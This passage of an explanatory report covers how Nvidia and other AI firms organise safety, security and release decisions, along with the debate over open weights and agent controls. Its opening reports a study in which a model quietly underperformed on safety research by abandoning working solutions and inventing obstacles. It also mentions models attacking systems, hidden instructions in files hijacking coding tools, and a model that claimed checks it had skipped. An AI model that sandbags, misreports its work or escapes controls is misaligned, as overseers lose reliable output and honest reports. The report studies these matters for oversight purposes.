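OpenAI found a serious problem with relying on this labour. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which it published on 4 November 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when it was presented as research to make models more capable.

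At those rates, a safety team would need to assign 160 items to get as many finished as a capabilities team gets from 100. It might not realise this, because a failed attempt at hard research looks normal and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. If a company gave both teams the same number of agents, the safety team would fall behind even though its budget looked equal.

The drop coincided with ethical doubts from the model. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks, like teaching models to evade monitors. After a refusal, the researchers would at least know to find another method or assign a person. The result does not show that Astra does worse on all safety research. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, though the gap grew during reinforcement learning.

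The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. A team that had carefully checked Sol's work would have had good reason to trust it, but could then have lost more than a third of its output on such tasks by switching to the newer, more capable model. Safety teams that use agents therefore need people to repeat the comparison for every new model and read enough failed attempts to tell hard problems from invented ones.

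## Chipmakers' established functions: product security, functional safety and content safety

Nvidia had employed safety and security staff for years before it announced an AI Safety and Security Engineering team in July 2026. They worked on flaws in its products, failures in its car computers, harmful output from its language models, and attacks on AI systems. Only some of this work resembles that at OpenAI or Anthropic, because a company that mainly sells chips needs to prevent different accidents.

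### Product security

Nvidia's chips run other companies' programs, sometimes for several customers at once. A flaw in a chip, or in the software that operates it, could let an attacker read data belonging to people Nvidia has never dealt with. The company therefore hires researchers to find such flaws before attackers do. Its job posting *Offensive Security Researcher* lists a salary of $224,000 to $425,500 a year. An older copy of the posting specifies work on embedded firmware (the low-level software built into a device) and critical system software. The researcher also builds working demonstrations of the attacks, which make it harder for a product team to dismiss a flaw as theoretical.

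An *Offensive Hardware Security Researcher* at Nvidia looks for weaknesses in the chip designs themselves. Nvidia can update a driver on a customer's machine but can't redesign a chip it has already shipped, so the researcher also helps build protections into later designs.

Nvidia also rents out AI supercomputers through DGX Cloud. In August 2026 it advertised for a manager to lead engineers who secure hundreds of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). The advertised salary was 245,000 to 295,000 Canadian dollars a year (Nvidia's *Senior Engineering Manager, Infrastructure Security Engineering* (2026)). One risk is that an intruder could use one customer's account to reach another's data. The manager would work across teams with "influence rather than authority". For example, if the networking team wanted to keep a risky setting, the manager would have to persuade that team to change it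 or take the matter to executives.

AI developers also depend on chipmakers' product security. OpenAI and Anthropic can limit which employees may copy their model weights, but the weights must be loaded into chip memory whenever a model runs.

### Functional safety

Nvidia sells computers for self-driving cars, where a fault can kill someone within seconds. Nvidia's job advert *Lead Safety Architect* (2026) offers $224,000 to $356,500 and requires at least twelve years' experience. The architect defines what the driving system must do to stay safe, improves its safety metrics, and reports to management on whether it is ready.

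The posting lists several standards, including ISO 26262, the main international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it list the ways an electronic system could malfunction. They rate each malfunction by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm, and how easily the driver could avoid that harm. These ratings produce a level from A to D, with D the strictest. A steering failure at motorway speed would typically be rated D. For functions at that level, the safety assessor must be independent of the department developing them, with separate management, resources and release authority, a requirement that AI developers are still debating.

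ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a car can also cause harm when every part works as designed, for example if its software fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 21448, also named in the posting, covers such cases, which are closer to the problems of AI models.

Halos is Nvidia's safety programme for vehicles and other machines. Nvidia's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safety* (2026) describes hardware, software, tools and models that cover a driving system "from cloud to car", with separate computers to train the system, simulate traffic and run the car. In Nvidia's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report*, chief executive Jensen Huang calls the company's platform an ingredient that carmakers need to bring self-driving vehicles to market. The carmaker still has to make the whole vehicle safe.

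### Content safety and evaluation

Nvidia also develops language models, including the open Nemotron family. In February 2026 it advertised for a scientist to build "moderator models", which check the output of other models, and to create training data that makes models safer (Nvidia's *AI Safety Scientist, Deep Learning* (2026)). A more junior post, Nvidia's *Machine Learning Engineer, AI Safety*, was open until the end of August and paid $124,000 to $241,500. Both postings list bias and hateful, sexual and violent content as harms to prevent.

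The two job postings also combine content safety with product security, so the same engineer might test whether a model insults users and whether it leaks its training data. Neither mentions biological weapons or loss of control, the main subjects of the AI developers' frameworks.

Nvidia's *Senior Technical Program Manager* (2026), posted in September, describes a broader role. It pays $168,000 to $322,000 and involves running safety planning for Nemotron, including tests for "frontier risks" and for agents that misuse tools or act with too much autonomy. For instance, an agent told to tidy a company's files might also delete the backups.

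### Several red teams

Nvidia's AI Red Team has tested many AI systems for security weaknesses over several years. *AI Red Team*, Nvidia's collection of the team's posts, includes posts from autumn 2025 about AI coding tools that attackers turn against the programmers using them. An instruction hidden in a file could make such a tool run a command that sends the programmer's passwords to the attacker.

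Other groups at Nvidia do similar work. The security team for its networking products advertised for its own *Senior AI Safety Red Teamer* in a listing that came down in October 2025. The same team also advertised for a *Senior AI Security Researcher* in Tel Aviv. A separate posting with the same title covers the risks of frontier models and agents. Nvidia's *Red Team Operator* is a more traditional job in the Offensive Security Team, simulating real attacks on the company's products, services and infrastructure.

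| Work | Post | Annual pay, before equity | Example of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product security | Offensive security researcher | $224,000–425,500 | An attacker takes over a machine through its firmware |
| Cloud security | Engineering manager, DGX Cloud | C$245,000–295,000 | An intruder reaches another customer's data |
| Functional safety | Lead safety architect | $224,000–356,500 | A self-driving car crashes |
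| Content safety | Machine learning engineer | $124,000–241,500 | A model produces hateful or violent content |
| Model evaluation | Senior programme manager | $168,000–322,000 | An agent takes a damaging action |

The content safety post has the lowest pay, partly because it asks for only two years' experience, so the table is weak evidence of how much Nvidia values each field.

### The frontier risk assessment

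*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), which applies from August 2025, explains how Nvidia rates the risks of its own models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among twelve published policies, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. It is an odd member of that group because Nvidia states there that it is not developing frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence.

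Nvidia first scores a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy. The highest of the three scores determines who must approve the model.

| Score | Examples | What Nvidia requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Monitoring stock in shops; generating text | Engineers document test results |
| 3 | Healthcare; vehicles; discovering molecules | Engineers also document protections, with periodic review |
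| 4 | Defence; identifying people by their bodies; autonomous agents under human oversight | A detailed assessment and approval by the head of the business unit |
| 5 | A wide variety of undefined capabilities; agents that act without the user's approval | A detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee |

This works well for a model with a clear purpose. Software that spots objects in a shop gets a low score, but a higher one if surgeons use it to track instruments. General-purpose models are harder to score. A chatbot generates text, which scores 2, but it also has a wide variety of capabilities, which scores 4 if they are "distinct" and 5 if they are "undefined". The choice between those two words determines whether the head of a business unit can approve the model or it goes to the committee. A model with no intended industry gets the lowest possible score for use, although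 people could use it for almost anything.

The detailed assessment borrows from functional safety. Teams specify the conditions in which a product should work, list the hazards and give each a risk score:

Risk = likelihood × severity × observability

Likelihood runs from 1 to 4. Severity is the sum of two scores, for how long the harm lasts and how suddenly it starts. Observability is also the sum of two scores, for how hard the hazard is to detect and to predict. Each of these four scores runs from 0.5 to 2, so severity and observability each run from 1 to 4, and the overall score runs from 1 to 64.

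A model that frequently helps to spread disinformation would score 4 for likelihood. The harm is permanent (2) and spreads rapidly (1), and the hazard is hard to detect (1) and occurs at random (2), so the risk score is 4 × (2 + 1) × (1 + 2) = 36. If filters reduce the likelihood to 2, a limit on requests lowers the speed score to 0.5, and hidden watermarks lower the detection score to 0.5, the risk score falls to 2 × (2 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 2) = 12.5. Simkin and colleagues give a similar example in which the same three protections cut the risk from 49 to 5. Those figures must be illustrative, because no combination of the published values gives 49.

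The formula can help engineers compare protections, but it has no term for the number of people harmed, so a sudden, permanent injury is rated equally severe whether it affects one person or ten thousand. That is a serious omission in a document about frontier risks, though a model that scored 5 at the start would still need the committee's approval.

The assessment covers four dangers from frontier models: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. It omits loss of control and automated AI research, although autonomy affects the first score. Nvidia acknowledged that few public tests measured frontier risks directly and suggested adapting others, such as using a chemistry benchmark to check whether a model can design toxic compounds. Engineering teams choose their own protections, with closer oversight of riskier models.

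Nvidia is less clear about who applies all this. The assessment mentions separate risk management teams with authority to intervene in development schedules and launch decisions, without naming them. Nvidia's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* puts the Head of AI & Legal Ethics in charge of the company's work on trustworthy AI, supported by product and risk teams. The same report says the AI Ethics Committee "advises" on generative AI and has members from engineering, business, research, public policy and legal departments. But the risk assessment gives this committee as an example of an independent body that approves the riskiest models. An advisory committee may not have the power to reject a model, and one with members from the business side is independent only if they don't judge their own products.

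Nvidia promised to review the assessment regularly, but the August 2025 version is the latest known, and the sustainability report still links to it. In March 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition, in which eight other companies, including Mistral AI and Thinking Machines Lab, would help it advance open, "frontier-level" models. Readers can therefore no longer rely on the assessment's statement that Nvidia has no frontier models in development, although the announcement does not strictly contradict it, since "frontier-level" may mean as good as the best models rather than better.

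### Who answers for AI risk

Nvidia's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) describes three board committees, for audit, compensation, and nominations and governance. None is responsible for AI, which the full board oversees as part of the "business model". The board treats product quality and safety as a separate subject. After reviewing their own work, the directors decided to focus on AI regulations and uses of AI, among other things.

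Nvidia's account of risk oversight names no executive in charge of AI risk, and the company has no chief compliance officer. Senior managers handle the main risks in their own areas. The internal audit team runs the yearly risk assessment on management's behalf and also gives the board independent assurance about controls. In the three lines model, these two jobs belong to different people, because auditors may be reluctant to criticise a process they run.

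Responsibility for security is clearer. According to Board Cybersecurity's *NVIDIA CORP 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026), a copy of part of Nvidia's annual report, the chief security officer reports to the senior vice president of software engineering. The officer therefore works for someone who has products to deliver, as do the evaluators at Calder, the invented AI developer. But the officer also briefs the audit committee regularly and reports to the full board every year, so the directors don't have to rely on the head of software to learn about security problems.

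### AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and Huawei

Other chipmakers also have long-standing product security functions. In January 2018, after researchers disclosed the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, Intel reorganised its own and created a group called Intel Product Assurance and Security under a senior executive. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next, and an attacker could exploit those guesses to read another program's data. Spectre also affected AMD's processors. AMD and Huawei have incident response teams that take reports of vulnerabilities and coordinate the fixes, and Qualcomm publishes regular security bulletins.

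Intel has also used a multidisciplinary internal council to review AI projects during development. The council is closer to Google's advisory councils than to OpenAI's process for approving a model.

None of these four companies is on METR's list of twelve developers. They may still test their models, since a company can do so without publishing a policy. AMD and Huawei have both released open-weight language models, so they face some of the same questions as Nvidia.

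### Chips, open weights and the decision to release

When OpenAI decides whether to release a model, it considers what the model could help someone do. This makes little sense for a chip, because the same GPU can be used to forecast the weather or to train a model that breaks into networks, and no test before the sale could show how a buyer will use it. A chipmaker can usefully check whether the chip leaks data or fails dangerously, and product security and functional safety already cover both.

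A chipmaker's nearest equivalent to a release decision is its choice of customers. Governments decide much of this through export controls. Nvidia's board has assigned trade compliance to its nominating and governance committee.

The reasoning weakens once a chipmaker publishes its own models. Nvidia releases nearly one new model or dataset a day on the sharing site Hugging Face. Most could hardly cause a catastrophe, but releasing a capable general-purpose model with open weights requires more care than releasing one that OpenAI runs on its own computers. OpenAI can improve the filters, close an account or withdraw the model. Nvidia can do none of this to a copy that someone has already downloaded, and the user can retrain that copy until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

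Some of the protections in Nvidia's risk assessment work only for models that the company hosts. They include limiting requests, rolling a model back to an earlier version and removing it from the market. A team can also lower a model's score from 5 to 4 by using technical controls to restrict it to the conditions in which it was tested, but users who have the weights may be able to remove those controls. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are fewer ways to reduce the risks of a downloadable model.

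In October 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft published guidance for businesses on the risks of open-weight models, according to Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026). Scale AI, which sells a service for training such models further, gives the example of a defence agency analyst who runs a model on a network with no outside connection. The analyst might ask for a summary of reports on a chemical plant accident, and then for a way to cause one. The developer can't see either request, so the model has to refuse the second.

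Nvidia and its partners also released a set of tests called Model Risk Bench. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) explains that some of the risks had no public test, so Scale built new ones. Each pairs a request that the model should refuse with a similar, legitimate one that it should complete, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything. These tests help customers who want a safe model, but they do little to stop someone from downloading the same weights and training the model to be dangerous.

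For that person, Nvidia's last real chance to prevent harm is before publication. The company already requires models to meet certain conditions and datasets to be approved before release. In September it advertised for a programme manager who would "establish governance" for judging how serious a safety finding is and whether it should affect a release. The manager would also make sure staff document approvals, exceptions and any decision to accept a risk. Nvidia did not specify in the posting who may accept a risk, the decision closest to the one OpenAI's chief executive makes.

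Nvidia could argue that its models add little marginal risk if people can already download equally capable ones. This argument is stronger when the comparison is with other open models, because a closed model with good filters does not give an attacker the same opportunities. But the Nemotron Coalition aims to make open models better, and if it succeeds, Nvidia will have no equally capable open model to cite.

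The law may also require more of Nvidia. California's framework rules for large developers will apply to it in full if it trains a large enough model, because its revenue of $215.9 billion in the last fiscal year is more than 400 times the state's revenue threshold.

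## Nvidia's new AI Safety and Security Engineering team

In late July 2026 Nvidia advertised for the first members of a team called AI Safety and Security Engineering. The team builds AI tools that find and repair flaws in software, so its work is closer to Nvidia's older product security jobs than to the safety teams at OpenAI or Anthropic. Nvidia did not respond when Business Insider asked about the team, and nearly everything known about it comes from the job postings.

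### Five jobs

The most senior post is Nvidia's *Distinguished Engineer, AI Safety and Security Engineering* (2026), listed on a job site with the date 28 July. Nvidia wanted a "founding technical leader" to design the system the team would use, set its engineering standards and mentor the first engineers. The job included turning early prototypes into a dependable product, so Nvidia may already have had prototypes by then.

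Nvidia's *Senior Manager, AI Safety and Security Engineering* role involves hiring the team, delivering its roadmap and reporting its progress to the rest of the company. The engineer therefore decides how the tools should work, and the manager decides who builds them and when. Nvidia did not specify who decides if the engineer wants to rebuild an unreliable component but the manager has promised a working version by next month.

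Three more junior posts in Nvidia's AI Safety and Security Engineering team cover the daily work: *Security Research Engineer*, *Evaluation and ML Systems Engineer* and *Harness and Platform Engineer*. A harness is the software around an AI model that gives it tools, runs it and records what it does.

| Post | Main duty | Minimum experience | Annual pay, before equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguished engineer | Design the system and set standards | 18 years building complex systems | $320,000–488,750 |
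| Senior manager | Hire the team and deliver its roadmap | 12 years in software, 5 of them managing engineers | $272,000–431,250 |
| Security research engineer | Define what counts as a real flaw and a safe repair | 5 years in security research or software | $152,000–241,500 |
| Evaluation engineer | Measure how well the tools work | 5 years in machine learning or evaluation | $152,000–241,500 |
| Harness and platform engineer | Build the environment in which the AI agents run | 5 years in software | $152,000–241,500 |

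The Next Web's *Nvidia is building an AI safety team*, which relays Business Insider's report, calls the team "small but senior" and lists four of the five jobs, omitting the harness engineer. "Senior" fits the two leadership jobs better than the other three, which require only five years' experience. The security research engineer's pay range also ends just above $224,000, where the range for Nvidia's offensive security researchers starts.

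### Find, Validate, and Patch

Nvidia calls the team's programme "Find, Validate, and Patch". In the first step, for example, an AI agent might read a graphics driver's code and notice that the driver doesn't check the size of a memory request. It would then report that an attacker might be able to send an oversized request and read another program's data. The report may be wrong, because another part of the driver might reject such requests before they reach the faulty code.

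In the second step, the tools have to confirm that the flaw is "real and reachable". They might write a small program that sends an oversized request from an ordinary user's account, and check whether it gets any data back. This saves engineers a lot of work. If an agent reported 500 possible flaws, only 25 of them real, and engineers spent two hours on each, they would waste 950 hours on the false ones and would probably start to ignore the reports.

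The third step is to propose a repair. Nvidia wants repairs that fix the flaw, preserve the software's existing behaviour and pass a second round of validation. In the example, an agent could stop the attack by making the driver refuse all large requests, but this would break every legitimate program that needs a lot of memory. To validate a repair, the tools would rerun the original attack, try variations on it, and check that ordinary programs still work.

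People review the results, though Nvidia does not say exactly where in the process. The security research engineer sets standards "with reviewers" and documents the reasoning behind the methods for independent security reviews. Nvidia also expects the engineer to be sceptical of AI tools' output. It does not say who approves a repair before it goes into a product, or whether the team responsible for the driver must accept it.

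The evaluation engineer measures whether the whole process works. The engineer could, for example, plant 100 known flaws in a copy of some software and count how many the agents find, how many false reports they make and how many of their repairs break something. Nvidia wants every result to be traceable to the code and run that produced it. The harness engineer makes that possible by keeping the environments and tools consistent, so that colleagues can repeat an experiment. The current version builds on NeMo, Nvidia's existing software for AI agents.

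### A broad name for a narrow mandate

According to The Next Web, the team's second task is to vet AI agents before deployment. That would make its work much more like that of evaluators at an AI developer, but none of the five postings lists this duty.

The evaluation engineer tests only agents that look for software flaws. Such a test might show that an agent catches 80 of 100 planted flaws, but not whether a customer service agent would delete a company's records. Experience of measuring how agents behave is optional for the job. Nvidia makes its broadest statement in the introduction to the distinguished engineer's post, where it says the engineer's roadmap will "dictate how NVIDIA designs, tests, and validates its safety-critical AI systems". The duties listed below it cover only the harness, engineering standards, the Find, Validate, and Patch roadmap, and mentoring.

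Reporters may have taken that sentence at face value, or read "builds and evaluates AI-powered tooling" to mean vetting other people's agents. They may also have seen a different vacancy, which did not carry the new team's name. Until at least 22 August, Nvidia was advertising for a security researcher to help make its AI systems "trustworthy, resilient, and secure", at $224,000 to $431,250 depending on level.

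The team's name is still defensible. Models from several developers broke into real systems during tests in 2026, and software with fewer exploitable flaws gives a model fewer ways to escape a test environment. So a team that repairs drivers and firmware could help contain AI as well as stop human attackers. But it would not find out why a model tried to escape, or whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. None of the five jobs requires experience in alignment or dangerous-capability evaluation.

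### What the postings leave out

Nvidia does not name the executive above the team in any of the five postings. Four of them end with a paragraph about Nvidia's growth in "Confidential Computing and Data". The team could therefore belong to a division that works on confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, but a recruiter may just have reused the text. The senior manager will work with the leaders of evaluation, security and platforms, which suggests that those leaders run separate groups.

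Nvidia also doesn't say how large it plans to make the team. There were at least five vacancies, and one posting can cover several hires. Nvidia marked each as an "existing vacancy", so it was probably trying to fill actual jobs rather than collect applications for later. It promised to accept applications only until 30 July, two days after the date on the distinguished engineer's post. It may already have had candidates in mind or have extended the deadline.

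The team has no stated say over the release of Nvidia's models. Under the company's 2025 risk assessment, the heads of business units or an independent committee approve the riskier ones. If the new team found a serious flaw in the software that runs a Nemotron model, someone else would still decide whether to delay the model. The distinguished engineer has to keep safety standards visible "without hindering engineering velocity", which suggests that the role doesn't include the power to stop a launch.

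Nvidia also does not say whether outsiders will see any of the work. In the senior manager's post, it argues that trust in AI grows through "participation, transparency, and broad scientific scrutiny", but a few sentences later it says results earn trust through internal review. The security research engineer works on "NVIDIA-internal targets". Nvidia has good reason to keep some work internal, since publishing a flaw before customers have installed the fix would help attackers. It could later publish its methods, its error rates and the flaws it has fixed, but it has not promised to.

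### Why Nvidia thinks open weights improve security

In all five postings, Nvidia says it believes open-weight models are "foundational to American AI leadership" and to cybersecurity. This is unusual in an advertisement for a software engineer. Nvidia had made the same case days earlier in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Palantir. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang shared the letter in his first post on X, adding that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity".

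The letter appeared a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the company said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Fortune, the release led policymakers in Washington to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, writes that Microsoft led the work on the letter and interprets it as an attempt to prevent open weights from being restricted in the name of safety. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including OpenAI.

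The signatories argue that, for security, defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. They also argue that many researchers can examine an open model and find its weaknesses, whereas a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They add that if a few closed models run everything, a failure in one of them affects a large part of the economy.

Nvidia gives an example in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face staff tried to investigate with closed AI tools, but the tools refused because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

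This is good evidence that defenders sometimes immediately need a model that won't refuse, but weaker evidence that the model's weights must be public. A closed developer could have given Hugging Face vetted access in advance, as Google does for cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program. But a company that can download a model doesn't have to wait for vetting or depend on being invited, and it doesn't have to send records of a break-in to another firm, which some victims would not want to do.

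### The objection, and Nvidia's interest

Critics reply that published weights help attackers as much as defenders. According to The Next Web, researchers have documented a "safety gap", in which open models match the best closed ones in ability but have weaker safeguards. The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* partly acknowledges this problem, describing the risks as "real and distinct" because the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace. Nvidia conceded less when it announced the alliance, writing that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems".

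The letter's comparison with open-source software is also incomplete. A programmer can find the faulty lines in open-source code, correct them and send everyone the new version. The Find, Validate, and Patch programme depends on this. A harmful ability in a model is spread over billions of numbers that nobody can read like code, and the developer can't correct copies that people have already downloaded. Outside scrutiny can therefore reveal that an open model is dangerous without giving anyone a way to fix it.

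For cyberattacks, the balance depends largely on timing. An attacker needs only the first two of the programme's steps, because a confirmed, reachable flaw is already most of an attack. A defender must also complete the third, then wait for customers to install the repair. If everyone gets a capable model on the same day, attackers have an advantage wherever repairs are slow. This supports giving defenders a head start, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra's most advanced cyber functions. It gives less support to keeping weights closed permanently, because small organisations will still need to find flaws in older software.

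Nvidia has a commercial interest in the answer. Each organisation that runs an open model itself needs hardware, and Nvidia is the leading seller. A customer who uses Gemini through Google's cloud may be using Google's own chips. The Next Web argues that making agents more trustworthy also sells more chips, because companies hesitate to give agents access to sensitive data. Restrictions on open weights could also affect Nvidia's own models. Tom's Hardware reported that it released the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra in June. These interests make Nvidia a poor choice to judge how dangerous a particular open model is, but they don't make the security argument wrong, and several signatories of the letter don't sell chips.

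### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance around the time the job postings appeared. Its members build and share open tools for finding software flaws and controlling AI agents. The first list of partners included Microsoft, Hugging Face, Intel and SpaceX's AI business, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) guidelines would set up a confidential way to report incidents and near misses involving agents. The organisers would inform those affected, look for recurring failures and publish recommendations. This could be useful, since developers often disclosed intrusions weeks after they happened that summer. However, the developers with the most incidents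 to report were not on the alliance's first list of partners.

Several members have contributed tools similar to those Nvidia's new team is to build. Microsoft's tool uses several agents to find flaws, debate them and prove that an attacker could exploit them. Capital One, Cloudflare and Visa have published tools for similar work. The dispute over open weights also applies to these tools, because a criminal can download a program and use it to find and confirm flaws without fixing them.

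The Next Web noticed the overlap between the alliance and the job postings. The timing and the shared language about openness make it reasonable to suspect a connection, but Nvidia does not mention the team in its announcement of the alliance or its post on the SAFE guidelines, and it does not mention the alliance in the postings. Their scopes also differ, since the alliance works on software and agents that many organisations use, while the only targets Nvidia has specified for the team are the company's own.

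### The Open Agent Safety Platform

On 28 September Nvidia introduced the Open Agent Safety Platform, two pieces of software that control what AI agents can do while running. According to *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, OpenShell lets a company set rules for what an agent can access and enforces them in real time, while Sentry watches for suspicious behaviour and can isolate an agent within milliseconds.

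For example, a company might let an agent read its sales records but not send anything to outside addresses. OpenShell would block the agent from emailing the records to a stranger. If the agent then started searching for passwords, Sentry could cut it off from the network. Sentry can run on BlueField, a separate Nvidia processor, which would make it harder for an agent that took over the main computer to switch Sentry off.

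Justin Boitano, Nvidia's vice-president of enterprise AI, told reporters that the platform "could have stopped the breach" of Hugging Face if OpenAI had been using it. That is possible, but it is a seller's estimate for a new product. OpenAI would have needed to write the right rules, and Sentry would have needed to recognise the attack. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to a report by METR and Redwood Research cited in ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026).

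Anthropic, SpaceX and Microsoft were among dozens of partners. OpenAI, Google and Meta were not on Nvidia's list, though all three had disclosed the kind of incidents the platform is meant to prevent. Partners do not necessarily use the software on their own most advanced models, and Boitano would not comment on whether Anthropic or OpenAI planned to monitor training runs with it.

The platform matches what the press expected of the new team more closely than the July postings do, since it deals directly with what agents may do. But there is no public evidence that the team built it. The Straits Times report doesn't mention the team, and OpenShell was already in preview in March, four months before Nvidia advertised for the team's founding engineers. Nvidia (2026) credits its technical post about the platform to John Myers, Alex Watson, Ali Golshan and Ofir Arkin, none of whom is publicly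 known to belong to the team.

Both projects reflect Huang's view that AI safety is an engineering problem that does not call for more regulation or slower development. He has played down the risk of AI escaping human control while insisting on rigorous testing. A company with that view would naturally hire people to repair software and sell controls for agents, and would have less reason to create a committee that can refuse to release a model.

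### Since July

By early December Nvidia had not publicly named anyone hired for the five jobs. It may have filled them without an announcement, as companies usually do for engineers. However, a distinguished engineer who founds a team often becomes known through a talk or technical post.

In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion, according to The Straits Times. Once it owns the site, Nvidia will have to decide how to handle dangerous models that users upload, including ones it did not make. The July job postings, written before the agreement, do not include a role with that responsibility.

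Huang resigned as chief executive in November, and the board reinstated him on the 23rd, less than two weeks later, NPR reported. There is no sign that this affected the team. Its reporting line is unknown, so outsiders can't tell how many managers are between it and Huang, or whether it lost a sponsor while he was out. Nvidia continued its work on controlling agents, and in December it announced more infrastructure and software intended to give organisations "stronger governance" over how their agents operate.

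## Where the companies agree and differ, and whether safety staff should be independent

The table compares the six model developers and Nvidia. "Unknown" means no public source establishes the answer, though the company may well have an answer internally. Years in brackets mark details that may be out of date.

| Company | Executive above safety | Who runs dangerous-capability tests | Release authority | Who can overrule it | How staff report concerns |
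|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety | Subject leaders under Saachi Jain | Chief executive or a designated person | Board | Raising Concerns Policy; who handles complaints about the chief executive is unknown |
| Anthropic | Jared Kaplan for alignment (2024); Jack Clark for the Frontier Red Team (2025) | Frontier Red Team and alignment team | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, if a Risk Report relies heavily on marginal risk; otherwise unknown | To the officer or another executive; to a director if the complaint is about the officer |
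| Google DeepMind | Unknown; Shane Legg sponsored one team (2024) | Frontier Safety team (2024); assurance evaluators outside the development team | Launch Review forum, members unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Unknown; Natasha Crampton heads the Office of Responsible AI | Unknown; the AI Red Team attacks high-risk models | Unnamed governance executives or their delegates | Unknown | Unknown |
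| Meta | Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer (2025) | Preparedness, red teaming and alignment team | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nvidia | Unknown; the Head of AI & Legal Ethics leads work on trustworthy AI | Product engineering teams | Head of the business unit, or a committee for the riskiest models | Unnamed risk management teams may intervene | Unknown |

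The main similarity between the companies is that the people who test a model for dangerous abilities advise on its release but do not make the decision. No company is known to let them block a release. Where the decision-maker is known, it is usually an executive or a group of executives, most of whom are also responsible for the company's commercial results.

The companies differ mainly in whether a second person must approve the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive needs the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval, and in one situation the board's and the trust's as well. At OpenAI, one person can decide, though the board can later reverse the decision. Google and Microsoft leave the decision to groups whose members they don't name, so outsiders can't tell whether any member has no responsibility for the product.

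### Why put safety staff inside research

Safety staff who work beside the researchers can influence a model while it is still changing, as Mark Chen argued when OpenAI merged its teams. For example, if they notice during training that a model has started claiming to have done checks it skipped, they can ask for different training data. A separate team that receives the finished model can only report the problem, add a filter or ask for a delay. Embedded staff also hear about mistakes that test results don't show, such as when Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning.

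Separation can also make colleagues less willing to talk. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) noted an apparent divide between product and safety teams at some developers and expected it to hinder an auditor. A researcher who sees evaluators as police may answer their questions accurately but not volunteer any other information.

These arguments support a shared boss only if access depends on who the boss is, and it often does. A research head can prioritise tests run by their own staff, while an outside team would have to negotiate for that priority, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found when it asked for computing power.

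### Why keep them out of it

A leader whose success depends on shipping models has a reason to interpret uncertain results in a model's favour, and can do so without suppressing anything. Suppose Calder, the invented developer, has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards if it solves half of 200 virology problems. The new model solves 96, or 48%. With 200 problems, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the true rate could easily be above half. The head of research can truthfully write that the model scored below the threshold, without testing further. Someone with no stake in the release date would be more likely to test the model on another 400 problems.

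The same leader also influences the result earlier, by deciding how many evaluators to hire, how long they get with the model and which of them to promote. An evaluator who knows this may not run a test that would cause trouble. Since nobody has been overruled, there is no dispute to bring to a board.

Schuett makes a similar point about evaluations during training. The people who develop the model often run these themselves, and they may "consciously or not" play down worrying results. A promise to pause gives them more reason to do so, because a pause is so expensive that everyone involved would prefer to find the existing safeguards adequate. Schuett suggests that auditors could attend discussions of the results, challenge biased interpretations, and check whether staff were following the company's safety framework in substance or only in form.

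### What Schuett's two papers add

Schuett's earlier paper on the three lines model gives three reasons to expect the model to reduce harm. It could expose risks that nobody is managing because two teams each think the other is responsible for them. It could identify practices that look good on paper but don't work, which Schuett considers one of the best arguments for the model. And it could give directors information that doesn't come from the executives they are supposed to oversee.

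The later paper focuses on the third line, internal audit. A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of audit tells it how much to trust that estimate. In Calder's case, the risk officer might report a low chance that the new model would help a novice make a virus. The auditor would report that the estimate is based on one test, which the evaluators designed in a week.

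Schuett also proposes internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers. For example, an engineer might see early signs that a model seeks power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for objecting. Auditors who report to the board can pass the complaint on to it without sending secrets outside the company. This would fill a gap at OpenAI, whose frameworks include no direct way for such an engineer to reach the board.

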